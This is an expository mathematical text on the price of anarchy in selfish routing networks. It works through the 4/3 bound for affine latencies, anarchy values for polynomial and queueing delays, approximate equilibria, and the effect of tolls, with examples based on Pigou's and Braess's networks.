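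The difficulty is to find a lower bound on the optimal flow's total travel time knowing only the Nash flow f, whose total travel time is C(f). Roughgarden and Tardos split the traffic into two halves. Routing the first half takes a total travel time of at least C(f)/4, and adding the second half increases the total by at least C(f)/2. Any flow that carries all the traffic therefore has a total travel time of at least ¾ · C(f).

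### Half of a Nash flow

An affine latency ℓ(x) = ax + b has marginal cost 2ax + b. At half the traffic, the marginal cost is

ℓ*(x/2) = 2a · (x/2) + b = ax + b = ℓ(x).

So the marginal cost of an edge at half its traffic equals its latency at full traffic. Let f/2 be the flow that sends half as much traffic as f along every path. Adding up the edges of a path P gives

ℓ*_P(f/2) = ℓ_P(f).

For each commodity, the Nash flow f uses only paths of least latency. A path's marginal cost under f/2 equals its latency under f, and f/2 uses the same paths as f, so f/2 uses only paths of least marginal cost. By the equivalence, f/2 is an optimal flow for half the traffic. Under f/2, every path that commodity i uses has marginal cost L_i, the time that each of its travellers spends in the full Nash flow.

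In Pigou's network, f/2 sends half a unit along the narrow link and nothing along the wide one, which is the optimal way to route half a unit of traffic.

The total latency of f/2 is easy to compare with that of f:

C(f/2) = Σ_e (¼ · a_e f_e² + ½ · b_e f_e) ≥ ¼ · Σ_e (a_e f_e² + b_e f_e) = ¼ · C(f).

Halving the traffic halves the number of travellers and cuts each one's travel time by at most half.

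### Adding the other half

The remaining traffic of commodity i is r_i/2. If each unit of it adds at least L_i to the total travel time, the remaining traffic of all commodities adds at least ½ · Σ r_i · L_i, which is C(f)/2. The condition seems plausible because L_i is the marginal cost when the extra traffic starts to arrive, and each edge's marginal cost only rises with traffic.

But the best flow for all the traffic need not be f/2 with more traffic added. In the Braess network with its free middle edge, f/2 sends half a unit across the middle, while the optimal flow for one unit leaves the middle empty. Getting from f/2 to the optimal flow can therefore mean taking traffic off some edges, and the proof has to show that the travel time this saves cannot bring the total below the estimate.

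Convexity settles this. By the tangent inequality from the proof of the equivalence, every flow g that carries the full traffic satisfies

C(g) ≥ C(f/2) + Σ_e ℓ*_e(f_e/2) · (g_e − f_e/2).

The inequality allows for edges that lose traffic as well as edges that gain it. Replacing ℓ*_e(f_e/2) with ℓ_e(f_e) turns the sum into

Σ_e ℓ_e(f_e) · g_e − ½ · Σ_e ℓ_e(f_e) · f_e.

The first part is what g would cost if every latency stayed at its Nash value. Because f is a Nash flow, this is at least C(f). The part we subtract is exactly C(f)/2. Therefore

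C(g) ≥ C(f/2) + ½ · C(f) ≥ ¾ · C(f),

and taking g = f* gives C(f) ≤ (4/3) · C(f*).

Only the halving step needs affine latencies. The step about added traffic holds whenever x · ℓ(x) is convex on every edge, and Roughgarden and Tardos state it as a separate lemma. If h is an optimal flow for rates r_i and L*_i is the common marginal cost of commodity i's paths, then any flow that carries (1 + δ) · r_i for each commodity costs at least C(h) + δ · Σ r_i · L*_i.

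### The steps on two links

For the links with latencies x + 1 and 2x, the flows in the proof are:

| | Traffic on x + 1 | Traffic on 2x | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash flow f | 1/3 | 2/3 | 16/12 |
| Half flow f/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Optimal flow f* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15/12 |

Under f/2, the marginal costs of the two links are 2 · (1/6) + 1 and 4 · (1/3). Both equal 4/3, the latency of each link in the Nash flow, so f/2 is optimal for half a unit of traffic. Its total travel time is 5/12, slightly more than the guaranteed minimum of C(f)/4 = 4/12. Routing the other half unit adds at least ½ · (4/3) = 8/12, so any flow for the whole unit has a total travel time of at least 13/12.

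The true optimum is 15/12. The lower bound is 2/12 smaller because it ignores the rise in marginal cost as the second half unit of traffic is added. On an affine edge whose latency has slope a, changing the traffic by d changes total travel time by exactly a · d² more than the tangent estimate. Going from f/2 to f* adds 1/3 to the first link and 1/6 to the second, so the total difference is 1 · (1/9) + 2 · (1/36) = 1/6.

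The actual ratio between the Nash flow and the optimum in this network is 16/15, far below 4/3.

### Networks that reach 4/3

In Pigou's network, every bound in the proof holds with equality. The half flow has total travel time ½ · ½ = ¼, a quarter of C(f) = 1. The other half unit takes the wide link, where the latency is always 1, so it adds ½. The sum is ¾, the optimum.

The Braess network with its middle edge also reaches the bound. The total travel time is 2 in the Nash flow, ½ in the half flow and 3/2 in the optimal flow. Going from the half flow to the optimal flow adds 1, half of the Nash total, even though the traffic on the middle edge falls from ½ to 0.

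The ratio is 4/3 only if every quantity the proof discards is zero. This requires that the edges used by the Nash flow have no constant term, that the optimal flow uses only paths that are fastest at the Nash latencies, and that every edge whose latency increases with traffic carries exactly half as much in the optimal flow as in the Nash flow. The example with latencies x + 1 and 2x has a ratio below 4/3 because the first link has a constant term and carries more traffic in the optimal flow than in the Nash flow.

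Real trips take time even on empty roads, so keeping the constant terms gives a better bound. If the travellers in the Nash flow would need a share η of their actual total time to cover the same routes on empty roads, then Σ b_e f_e = η · C(f). The cost of the half flow is then (1 + η)/4 of C(f), and the proof gives

C(f) ≤ C(f*) / (¾ + η/4).

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, derive the same formula when the share is at least η on every edge. They quote a 2005 estimate that peak trips in Los Angeles, the most congested city in the United States, took 1.75 times as long as trips on empty roads. If latencies were affine, that figure would mean selfish routing could raise total travel time by at most 12 per cent over the optimum. Delays on real roads usually grow faster than affine functions, which makes the limit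 higher.

### What the potential alone can prove

Roughgarden and Tardos also give a quicker argument with a weaker result. On an affine edge, the total latency is ax² + bx and the edge's term in the potential Φ is ½ax² + bx. The total latency of any flow therefore lies between its potential and twice its potential. Since the Nash flow minimises the potential,

C(f) ≤ 2Φ(f) ≤ 2Φ(f*) ≤ 2C(f*).

If the latencies are polynomials of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients, the same argument gives a bound of p + 1, because integrating x^p divides it by p + 1. Roughgarden and Tardos knew of no earlier bound of this kind, but for affine latencies it gives 2, which is higher than 4/3. In Pigou's network, the four quantities in the chain are 1, 1, 5/4 and 3/2. For the links with latencies x + 1 and 2x, the chain gives a lower bound of only 8/12 on the optimum, while the marginal-cost argument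 gives 13/12.

Doubling the potential counts every constant term twice, while the marginal cost 2ax + b counts it once. In Pigou's optimal flow, the doubled potential therefore counts two hours for each driver on the wide link, whose trip takes one hour.

The quicker argument can't be refined to give 4/3 if it uses only the fact that x · ℓ(x) is at most twice the integral of ℓ from 0 to x. Other latency functions also have this property, and Roughgarden and Tardos note that contrived ones can make the bound of 2 tight. For example, suppose one road takes half an hour until it carries nearly one unit of traffic, then its latency climbs steeply to one hour at a full unit and stays there. A second road always takes an hour. If one unit of traffic routes itself selfishly, all of it takes the first road and spends an hour there. Moving a tiny fraction to the second road cuts nearly everyone's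 time to half an hour, so selfish routing takes almost twice the optimal total travel time.

### A proof without marginal costs

The 4/3 theorem does not depend on the equivalence. Correa and colleagues prove it from the frozen-cost inequality alone, which bounds C(f) by the cost of any other flow g at the Nash latencies:

C(f) ≤ Σ_e ℓ_e(f_e) · g_e = C(g) + Σ_e (ℓ_e(f_e) − ℓ_e(g_e)) · g_e.

A term in the last sum is positive only if g_e is below f_e, and it then equals a_e · (f_e − g_e) · g_e. On a graph of the latency function, this is the area of a rectangle inside a triangle with base f_e and height a_e · f_e. The largest such rectangle has half the triangle's area, or ¼ · a_e · f_e², which is at most a quarter of the edge's total latency in the Nash flow. Summing over the edges gives C(f) ≤ C(g) + ¼ · C(f), so C(f) ≤ 4/3 · C(g).

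This proof is shorter and needs no description of the optimal flow. It gives the same lower bound of 13/12 on the two links if we keep the exact areas. Marginal cost still determines where the rectangle is largest. Setting the derivative of its area, (ℓ_e(f_e) − ℓ_e(x)) · x, to zero gives ℓ*_e(x) = ℓ_e(f_e), which for an affine latency means x = f_e/2. The marginal-cost proof explains why half of the Nash traffic matters, since it is an optimal flow for half the demand.

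### A limit on Braess's paradox

The theorem also implies that, with affine latencies, opening any number of new roads can raise the total latency at equilibrium by at most a third. The old Nash flow is still possible in the larger network, so its total latency is at least that of the new optimum, which is at least ¾ that of the new Nash flow. The simplified Braess network reaches this bound, as its total latency rises from 3/2 to 2. In Braess's own example, which also has affine latencies, journey times rise from 83 to 92, or by about 11 per cent.

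Roughgarden and Tardos apply the same reasoning to a weight hung from a support by strings and springs, where stretched length corresponds to travel time. Cutting any number of the strings and springs can raise the weight by at most a quarter of its original distance from the support. They note that a similar limit applies to electrical networks, where removing a conducting link can improve conduction.

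### Travellers who judge times roughly

Drivers may not notice, or bother about, small differences between routes. Suppose that nobody switches unless the present route takes more than 1 + ε times as long as another. The cost of any flow g at the frozen latencies is then at least C(f)/(1 + ε), and the tangent inequality gives

C(g) ≥ (¼ + 1/(1 + ε) − ½) · C(f) = (3 − ε)/(4 + 4ε) · C(f).

The inequality holds even if the half flow is no longer optimal for half the traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos state this bound and report that it is the best possible. If travellers accept routes that are 10 per cent slower than the fastest, the ratio can rise from 1.33 to about 1.52.

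### Comparing with an optimal flow that carries more traffic

We can also ask how much extra traffic a planner could handle at the cost of the Nash flow. Let g carry 5/4 of the original traffic. At the frozen latencies it costs at least (5/4) · C(f), so the tangent inequality gives

C(g) ≥ (¼ + 5/4 − ½) · C(f) = C(f).

With affine latencies, the total latency of a Nash flow is therefore at most that of an optimal flow for a quarter more traffic. In Pigou's network, the least total latency for 5/4 units is 5/4 − ¼ = 1, the same as that of the Nash flow for one unit. Correa and colleagues prove this bound with their rectangles and credit Chakrabarty with finding it for routing in 2004.

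For arbitrary latencies, no constant bounds the ratio between the total latencies of the Nash flow and the optimum. If the narrow link in Pigou's network has latency x^p, the Nash flow still has total latency 1, while the optimal total falls towards zero as p grows. Roughgarden and Tardos prove that if latencies are continuous and nondecreasing, the total latency C(f) of a Nash flow f is at most that of an optimal flow carrying twice as much traffic. Their proof, which does not use ℓ*, raises each edge's latency to ℓ_e(f_e) wherever it is lower. This adds at most ℓ_e(f_e) · f_e to the edge's total latency, and so at most C(f) to the total latency of any flow. Every path of commodity i now has latency at least L_i, so a flow with twice the traffic has total latency at least 2C(f) under the raised latencies, and therefore at least C(f) under the original ones. The factor of two cannot be smaller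 in general. With latency x^p and slightly less than two units of traffic, the optimal total is below 1 if p is large enough, because the narrow link can carry almost a full unit with very little latency, leaving less than one unit for the wide link.

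## How is the price of anarchy computed for other latency functions?

The proof of the 4/3 bound halves the Nash flow because an affine edge's marginal cost at half its traffic equals its latency at full traffic. An edge with latency x^p has marginal cost (p + 1) · x^p, which equals the full-traffic latency when the traffic is scaled by (p + 1)^(−1/p). This factor is 0.5 for x, about 0.577 for x² and about 0.630 for x³. Adding a constant to the latency does not change it.

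If every latency has the form ax^p + b with the same p, as in the road-planning formula, scaling the Nash flow by a single factor makes it optimal for the traffic it carries, and the affine proof works with different constants. With mixed exponents the proof can fail. Suppose three units of traffic use three parallel links with latencies x, x² and x³. In the Nash flow each link carries one unit and has latency 1. Scaling this flow by a factor c gives marginal costs of 2c, 3c² and 4c³. The first two are equal only at c = 2/3 and the last two only at c = 3/4, so no scaled-down copy of this Nash flow is optimal for the traffic it carries.

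### A separate factor for each edge

Roughgarden repaired the proof in his 2002 paper by shrinking the traffic on each edge by its own factor. For an edge with Nash traffic f_e, choose λ_e between 0 and 1 so that

ℓ*_e(λ_e f_e) = ℓ_e(f_e).

Such a factor always exists when the latency is standard. The marginal cost of an empty edge is ℓ_e(0), which is at most ℓ_e(f_e), and the marginal cost at the Nash traffic f_e is at least ℓ_e(f_e). Since ℓ*_e is continuous, it equals ℓ_e(f_e) at some amount of traffic between 0 and f_e. On an edge with constant latency, any factor works.

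The shrunken amounts may not form a flow. Suppose one unit of traffic crosses an edge with latency x and then an edge with latency x². The shrunken amounts are 0.5 on the first edge and 0.577 on the second, so more traffic leaves the junction between them than reaches it. Roughgarden calls the result a pseudoflow. The equivalence theorem applies only to flows, so the proof can't begin, as the affine one did, by showing that the shrunken traffic is optimal. It instead uses the fact that any traffic edge e carries beyond λ_e f_e has a marginal cost of at least ℓ_e(f_e).

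### The anarchy value

The anarchy value of a latency function ℓ measures how much a planner could reduce total latency if travellers had a single alternative to an edge with that latency. Suppose r units of traffic choose between a link with latency ℓ(x) and one with constant latency ℓ(r). In the Nash flow everyone takes the first link, because it is never slower than the second, and the total latency is r · ℓ(r).

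A planner keeps traffic on the first link only up to the point where its marginal cost reaches ℓ(r). He therefore leaves λr there, where ℓ*(λr) = ℓ(r), and sends the rest to the constant link. Let μ = ℓ(λr)/ℓ(r) be the new latency of the first link as a fraction of its Nash latency. The planner's total is

λr · μ · ℓ(r) + (1 − λ)r · ℓ(r) = (λμ + 1 − λ) · r · ℓ(r),

so the Nash flow costs 1/(λμ + 1 − λ) times the optimum. The anarchy value of ℓ is the worst such ratio over all amounts of traffic:

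α(ℓ) = sup over r > 0 of 1/(λμ + 1 − λ).

Both λ and μ may depend on r. The anarchy value α(L) of a class L of latency functions is the supremum of α(ℓ) over the functions ℓ in L. In Pigou's network, λ and μ are both ½, so α = 1/(¼ + ½) = 4/3. A constant latency function has μ = 1, so α = 1.

### The upper bound

Roughgarden's theorem says that if all latencies in a network come from a standard class L, then

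C(f) ≤ α(L) · C(f*),

whatever the network's shape and however many commodities it has. The proof builds up the cost of the optimal flow on each edge, starting from the shrunken Nash traffic.

Choose λ_e for each edge as above, and let μ_e = ℓ_e(λ_e f_e)/ℓ_e(f_e), or 1 if ℓ_e(f_e) is zero. Since ℓ*_e is the derivative of x · ℓ_e(x),

f*_e · ℓ_e(f*_e) = λ_e f_e · ℓ_e(λ_e f_e) + ∫_{λ_e f_e}^{f*_e} ℓ*_e(t) dt.

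The marginal cost equals ℓ_e(f_e) where the integral starts, and it never falls as traffic grows. If f*_e is above λ_e f_e, the integral is therefore at least (f*_e − λ_e f_e) · ℓ_e(f_e). If f*_e is below λ_e f_e, the integral runs backwards and subtracts marginal costs that are at most ℓ_e(f_e), so the same bound holds. In both cases

f*_e · ℓ_e(f*_e) ≥ λ_e f_e · ℓ_e(λ_e f_e) + (f*_e − λ_e f_e) · ℓ_e(f_e).

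Writing ℓ_e(λ_e f_e) as μ_e · ℓ_e(f_e) and collecting terms turns the right-hand side into

(λ_e μ_e + 1 − λ_e) · f_e · ℓ_e(f_e) + (f*_e − f_e) · ℓ_e(f_e).

Now add up the edges. The second terms sum to the difference between the costs of f* and f when every latency stays frozen at its Nash value. No flow is cheaper than a Nash flow at those latencies, so the sum is at least zero and we can drop it:

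C(f*) ≥ Σ_e (λ_e μ_e + 1 − λ_e) · f_e · ℓ_e(f_e).

By the definition of the anarchy value, each bracket is at least 1/α(L), so the right-hand side is at least C(f)/α(L), which proves the theorem. The shrunken traffic need not be a flow, because the frozen-cost step compares f with f*, which are both flows.

On the three links with latencies x, x² and x³, each link contributes 1 to the total travel time of 3 at the Nash equilibrium. The brackets are 0.750, 0.615 and 0.528, so the optimum is at least their sum, 1.89. The true optimum is about 2.81, and the Nash total is only 7 per cent higher. The bound is loose here because the proof ignores the rise in marginal cost as each link takes traffic beyond its shrunken amount.

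### Two links are already a worst case

If the class L contains all constant latencies, the two-link networks that define α(L) use only latencies in L. Some of these networks have ratios arbitrarily close to α(L), and by the theorem no network with latencies in L has a ratio above α(L). The price of anarchy for L is therefore exactly α(L), even if we allow only networks with two parallel links.

This is what Roughgarden means by saying that the price of anarchy is independent of the network's topology. The worst case is no worse in larger networks, even though travellers with different destinations can get in each other's way there. Roughgarden attributes the worst case entirely to selfish travellers overcrowding a link that is useful when fewer of them take it.

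Many parallel links can replace a link with constant latency if the class L contains no constant functions but has, for every c > 0, a function with ℓ(0) = c. When enough links with this latency function share the traffic, each carries so little that its latency stays close to c. The worst-case network then needs many parallel links instead of two.

If even that is impossible, it is enough that some latency in L is positive on an empty edge. Suppose that every edge has latency 1 + x. On parallel links, the Nash flow and the optimal flow both split traffic evenly, so the ratio is 1. But suppose 9 units of traffic choose between a single edge and a great many separate routes of ten edges each. If everyone takes the single edge, the trip takes 10, the same as on an empty long route, so this is the Nash flow, with a total travel time of 90. A planner can leave 4.5 units on the single edge, where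 the trip then takes 5.5, and spread the rest so thinly over the long routes that their trips take barely more than 10. The total is then about 69.75, and the ratio is about 1.29. With more traffic and proportionally longer routes, the ratio gets arbitrarily close to 4/3.

The theorem's lower bound fails if every latency is zero on an empty edge. For example, the class of latencies ax has an anarchy value of 4/3, but every Nash flow is optimal because every latency has the same exponent. Roughgarden notes that general networks can have a higher price of anarchy than parallel links in related models where travellers tolerate slightly slower routes or each carry a sizeable share of the traffic.

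### Values for common classes

For ℓ(x) = x^p, the condition ℓ*(λr) = ℓ(r) reads

(p + 1) · λ^p · r^p = r^p,

so λ = (p + 1)^(−1/p). Then μ = λ^p = 1/(p + 1), and

λμ + 1 − λ = 1 − λ · p/(p + 1) = 1 − p · (p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p).

The anarchy value is one divided by this number. The amount of traffic r cancels, as would any coefficient in front of x^p. The anarchy value rises with p, so among the powers of x up to x^p, x^p has the largest.

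The price of anarchy for a polynomial latency function with several terms is at most that of its worst term. We can replace an edge with latency ax² + bx + c by three edges in a row with latencies ax², bx and c. Every trip takes as long as before, so the Nash flow and the optimal flow don't change, and every latency now has a single term. This argument requires nonnegative coefficients.

| Latency functions | Share λ | Latency ratio μ | Price of anarchy |
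|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 0.500 | 1/2 | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
| Quadratic | 0.577 | 1/3 | 1.626 |
| Cubic | 0.630 | 1/4 | 1.896 |
| Degree 4 | 0.669 | 1/5 | 2.151 |
| Degree p | (p + 1)^(−1/p) | 1/(p + 1) | grows like p/ln p |
| Queueing delay, limited load | 1/(1 + w) | w | ½(1 + 1/w) |

On Pigou's roads with latency x^p on the narrow link, the ratio grows like p/ln p because the planner can greatly shorten most trips by moving a small share of the drivers. When p is large, the share moved to the wide link, 1 − λ, is about ln(p + 1)/p. Those drivers each take an hour, and the rest take only 1/(p + 1) of an hour. For p = 100, the planner moves 4.5 per cent of the drivers, and the average trip falls from an hour to just over three minutes.

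In the last row, w stands for √(1 − R/u), where R is the most traffic the whole network may carry and u is the smallest edge capacity. The entry comes from a link with latency 1/(u − x) that carries R in the Nash flow. Its marginal cost u/(u − x)² equals 1/(u − R), its latency in the Nash flow, when u − x = √(u(u − R)) = u · w. The planner therefore leaves u(1 − w) on the link. Since R = u(1 − w²), this is a share 1/(1 + w) of the traffic, and the link's latency is multiplied by w.

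The price of anarchy is small at moderate loads but grows without limit as R approaches u. It is 1.21 when R is half of u, 2.08 at 90 per cent and 5.5 at 99 per cent. Part of this inefficiency comes from random service times. Roughgarden also treats queues with other distributions of service times, and his formula gives 1.89 at 90 per cent if every packet takes equally long to process.

Roughgarden admits that requiring the whole network's traffic to fit on its smallest edge is severe, but he remarks that the ratio stays bounded as long as Nash flows leave some minimum capacity unused on every edge. An operator who can't direct traffic can also buy capacity. If every edge's capacity doubles, the total delay under selfish routing is at most what optimal routing would have achieved on the old network. This follows from the theorem that a Nash flow's total delay is at most that of an optimal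 flow with twice the traffic, because a queue with double the capacity has half the delay at x packets that the old queue had at x/2.

### The same bounds without marginal costs

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, reach the same values from the frozen-cost inequality alone. For a latency function ℓ and an amount of traffic v, they define

β(v, ℓ) = max over x ≥ 0 of x · (ℓ(v) − ℓ(x)) / (v · ℓ(v)),

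and β as the supremum of this number over all v and all functions in the class. The numerator is the area of the rectangle from the affine proof, now drawn above a curved latency, and the denominator is the edge's total latency. With β in place of ¼, the steps of that proof give

C(f) ≤ C(g) + β · C(f)

for any other flow g, and therefore C(f) ≤ C(g)/(1 − β).

For standard latencies, 1/(1 − β) equals Roughgarden's bound α. The small rectangle's area, x · (ℓ(v) − ℓ(x)), is largest where its derivative is zero, so ℓ*(x) = ℓ(v). The best x is therefore λv, the amount of traffic the planner leaves on the link. The small rectangle then takes up a share λ(1 − μ) of the large one's area. Since 1 − λ(1 − μ) = λμ + 1 − λ, α = 1/(1 − β).

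The shorter proof applies more widely because it never differentiates a latency or requires x · ℓ(x) to be convex. Correa and colleagues show that if ℓ(cx) ≥ c · ℓ(x) for every c between 0 and 1, then β is at most ¼, so the 4/3 bound holds. Every concave latency satisfies this condition, including the smaller of x and 1, for which a Nash flow of the marginal-cost latencies need not be optimal. If instead ℓ(cx) ≥ c^n · ℓ(x), the bound for polynomials of degree n holds. The bridge's S-shaped latency 3x² − 2x³ satisfies this with n = 2, so in networks of such bridges and constant-time roads, the total travel time under selfish routing is at most 1.626 times the optimum.

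The proof also works when edges have hard limits on their traffic. An equilibrium is then a flow in which nobody has a faster route with room left on it, and its total travel time can be arbitrarily many times the optimum. For example, suppose we start with the Braess network with its zero-time middle edge, limit each of the two congestible edges to half a unit of traffic, and add a direct road that always takes M hours. If half of the traffic uses the middle route, it fills both limited edges, so the other half must take the direct road. The total travel time is then (M + 1)/2, compared with 3/2 when half of the traffic takes each outer route. But one equilibrium minimises the potential subject to the limits, and Correa and colleagues prove that its total travel time is at most 1/(1 − β) times the optimum.

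The marginal-cost proof requires narrower assumptions, but it shows what a planner would do. For each edge, it finds the traffic at which the planner would stop adding vehicles if the alternative took time ℓ_e(f_e), then uses these amounts to build a lower bound on the optimum. The rectangle proof only bounds a difference of latencies, and its link to optimal behaviour appears afterwards, when we look for the largest rectangle. With little extra work, it also shows that a Nash flow has no more total travel time than an optimal flow with 1 + β times the traffic, as Correa and colleagues prove in their geometric paper. The extra traffic is 25 per cent for affine latencies, 38 per cent for quadratic ones and 53 per cent for those of degree 4.

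A third argument, which Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, give for polynomials of degree at most d, also avoids ℓ*. It takes the Nash flow f and prices it at the latencies that some other flow g produces. If its cost falls by a share y of C(f), then

C(g) ≥ (1 − y · (1 − y)^(1/d)) · C(f).

This is because a latency of degree d can fall far only if much of the edge's traffic leaves, and that traffic must move to routes that were no faster in the Nash flow. The bracket is smallest at y = d/(d + 1), where it equals one over the price of anarchy.

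### Why real networks do better

The worst cases require a link that takes almost no time to cross when empty and a long detour whose travel time does not increase with traffic. Correa and colleagues report that in a 2005 computational study on realistic road networks, the largest ratio of equilibrium to minimum total travel time was 1.15, although the worst case for degree-4 latencies is 2.151.

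As with affine latencies, part of this gap disappears once the bound counts travel time on empty roads. If every edge, when empty, takes at least a share η of its Nash latency, the bound becomes

1/(1 − (1 − η) · β).

If congestion at most doubles travel times, η is ½ and the bound for degree 4 falls to 1.365. With the Los Angeles figure of 1.75, the bound on the excess over the least total travel time is about 30 per cent for degree 4, compared with 12 per cent for affine latencies. Whatever the shape of the latency functions, the ratio cannot exceed 1/η.

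The ratio of the Nash total travel time to the least possible total also depends on the amount of traffic. With r units on Pigou's two roads, the least possible total is r² up to r = ½ and r − ¼ beyond it. The Nash total is r² up to r = 1 and r beyond it. The ratio is 1 until r = ½, rises to 4/3 at r = 1, and then falls to about 1.14 at r = 2 and 1.03 at r = 10.

Cominetti and colleagues analyse how the price of anarchy depends on demand in networks with one origin and one destination. With affine latencies, the Nash flow changes its set of fastest paths at finitely many levels of demand, called breakpoints, though their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Between consecutive breakpoints, the price of anarchy is smooth and is either monotone or falls and then rises. Its maximum therefore lies at a breakpoint, which is r = 1 on Pigou's roads. The optimal flow changes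 its routes at demands half as large as the Nash flow's breakpoints, so at r = ½ on Pigou's roads, because halving a Nash flow under affine latencies gives an optimal flow for half the traffic.

The measurements they review fit this pattern. Studies of Boston, London and New York found that the ratio was 1 in light traffic, oscillated at intermediate levels and returned towards 1 as traffic grew. A study of students' commutes in Singapore also found a low ratio.

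For polynomial latencies, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy. In light traffic the externality term x · ℓ'(x) vanishes, so latency and marginal cost nearly agree. If all latencies have the same degree p, they become nearly proportional to x^p in heavy traffic, the case in which selfish routing is optimal. The limit of 1 does not hold for all latency functions. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020) describe a network with only three links whose price of anarchy stays at least a fixed amount above 1 at every level of traffic.

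With several origin-destination pairs, demand is a list with one number per pair, and the breakpoints become surfaces. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* proves that, for differentiable standard latencies, the price of anarchy is a differentiable function of this list except on a set of measure zero. With affine latencies, the demands divide into finitely many regions with flat sides, and the price of anarchy in each region is largest somewhere on the boundary.

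One of its examples has edges from A to B and from B to C, each with latency x, and a direct edge from A to C with latency x + 90. Suppose 30 units travel from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C. In the Nash flow, the 15 units go through B, which takes 45 + 45 = 90, the same as the empty direct edge. The total travel time is 4,050. A planner minimizing the total would send all 15 along the direct edge. Their travel time would rise to 105, but everyone else's would fall from 45 to 30. The total would then be 3,375, so the ratio of the Nash total to the minimum is 6/5.

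The same paper computes the ratio on a standard test network modelled on Sioux Falls, with 24 nodes, 76 links and 528 origin-destination pairs. With affine delays, it finds 247 breakpoints as all demands grow in proportion. In one region that it examines closely, the ratio never exceeds 1.0031. A kink can also come from travellers whose number stays fixed. With the road-planning latencies, one appears as traffic from node 10 to node 16 grows, when travellers from node 4 to node 16 stop using one of their routes.

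### When drivers tolerate slower routes

When drivers accept routes that take up to 1 + ε times as long as the fastest, the earlier bound compares their total latency with the optimum. Cheng and Jiang compare it with the total latency at Nash equilibrium in the same network.

Their example puts ten copies of Pigou's network in a row. In the Nash flow, everyone takes the narrow link in each copy and the trip takes 10 hours. Suppose instead that a different tenth of the drivers takes the wide link in each copy. Each narrow link then carries 0.9 of the traffic, so each driver spends 9 · 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours, while a driver who took only narrow links would need 9. A navigation app could therefore cut everyone's travel time by 9 per cent if drivers accepted routes 1.1 per cent slower than the fastest, and no network with affine latencies allows a larger saving at that tolerance.

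For latencies of degree d and a small tolerance ε, the total travel time can rise or fall by at most a fraction of about √(dε), however large the network. This bound follows from the third argument above. If drivers accept routes that are only slightly slower, the latencies in the new flow cannot be far below those in the Nash flow, so the share y must be small.

These changes depend on the network's shape, although the price of anarchy does not. In a series-parallel network, built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, the saving is at most about hε, where h is the number of edges on the longest route, and the increase is at most ε. In networks that contain Braess's crossing road, the total can change by order √ε even when no route has more than three edges. A driver's tolerance of 1 per cent can then change the total by several per cent in either direction.

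## Are travellers better off once they pay?

The total travel time in the theorem does not include tolls. On Pigou's roads, a toll worth half an hour on the narrow link cuts the average journey from 60 minutes to 45, but no traveller is better off. Drivers on the wide link still take 60 minutes, and drivers on the narrow link pay a toll worth the 30 minutes they save.

As with Knight's private owner, the revenue of ¼ equals the whole fall in total latency, so travellers gain only if the planner returns the money to them. If he divides it equally, each receives ¼, and his latency plus toll, less the refund, is ¾ on either link. The refund must not depend on the route, because if drivers on the narrow link got their own tolls back, they would again bear only its latency, and everyone would return to it.

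### Time plus toll

On other networks, travellers are worse off unless the toll revenue is returned to them. For the links with latencies x + 1 and 2x, the fixed marginal-cost tolls are ½ and 1. Every trip then costs 2 hours in time and tolls, compared with 1⅓ hours without tolls. The average journey is 5 minutes shorter, but each traveller's cost is 40 minutes higher. Refunding the revenue equally, ¾ of an hour each, brings the cost down to 1¼ hours.

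A planner may be unable to refund the tolls, or the toll may itself be a delay that benefits nobody. For these cases, Cole and colleagues (2005) ask which tolls minimise the sum of travel time and tolls. They prove that marginal-cost tolls never reduce this sum below its level without tolls if latencies are affine and all traffic has the same origin and destination.

The half flow from the 4/3 theorem gives a short proof. Let f be the Nash flow without tolls, and let T be the total of time and tolls at the optimal flow f*:

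T = Σ_e ℓ*_e(f*_e) · f*_e.

The 4/3 proof showed that going from f/2 to f* adds at least half of C(f):

C(f*) ≥ C(f/2) + ½ · C(f).

We can also estimate the change in the other direction, using the tangent inequality at f*:

C(f/2) ≥ C(f*) + Σ_e ℓ*_e(f*_e) · (f_e/2 − f*_e).

The optimal flow uses only paths of least marginal cost, so at these frozen marginal costs any flow for half the traffic costs at least T/2. The sum is therefore at least T/2 − T, and

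C(f/2) ≥ C(f*) − ½ · T.

Adding the two results gives T ≥ C(f). With one origin-destination pair, all travellers bear the same cost, so none of them gains. With several pairs, this proof shows only that travellers as a whole do not gain.

In a slightly different argument, Cole and colleagues note that a trip's time in the Nash flow equals the marginal cost of a trip when only half the traffic is present and routed optimally. They then use a 1978 result by M. A. Hall to show that this marginal cost cannot fall as the other half joins. Their theorem also covers latencies of the form ax^p + b with the same p on every edge. Marginal-cost tolls can lower time plus toll in some networks with latencies shaped like smoothed steps, but Cole and colleagues call their example contrived. They left open whether this can happen when all latencies are convex.

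### Tolls that nobody pays

Other tolls can leave travellers better off. In the Braess network, each traveller's time plus toll is still 2 under marginal-cost tolls, but only 3/2 under the toll of ½ on the middle edge, which nobody pays.

Once tolls are counted as part of the cost, no toll can make travellers better off on parallel links with continuous latencies. If tolls change the flow, some link carries more traffic than before. Its latency alone is at least as long as everyone's original journey, and at equilibrium every traveller bears the same cost as those on that link, so no one's total cost falls. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, prove this for any continuous increase in link costs.

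A high enough toll closes an edge, so the best tolls are at least as good for travellers as the best choice of edges to close. Cole and colleagues prove that they are no better in networks with affine latencies and one origin and destination. Suppose there were exceptions, and take one with the fewest edges. Under the best tolls, traffic must use every edge, since deleting an unused edge would give a smaller exception. Among the best tolls, choose those with the smallest sum. Lowering any positive toll slightly must then raise the cost of a trip, because otherwise the new tolls would be at least as good, with a smaller sum. But as long as every edge carries traffic, the cost of a trip changes linearly with each toll. Raising that toll slightly would therefore lower the cost, which contradicts the choice of the best tolls.

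With affine latencies, tolls can cut the average cost of a trip, counting both time and tolls, by at most a factor of 4/3, because the best they can do is produce the optimal flow without anyone paying. The Braess network reaches this limit.

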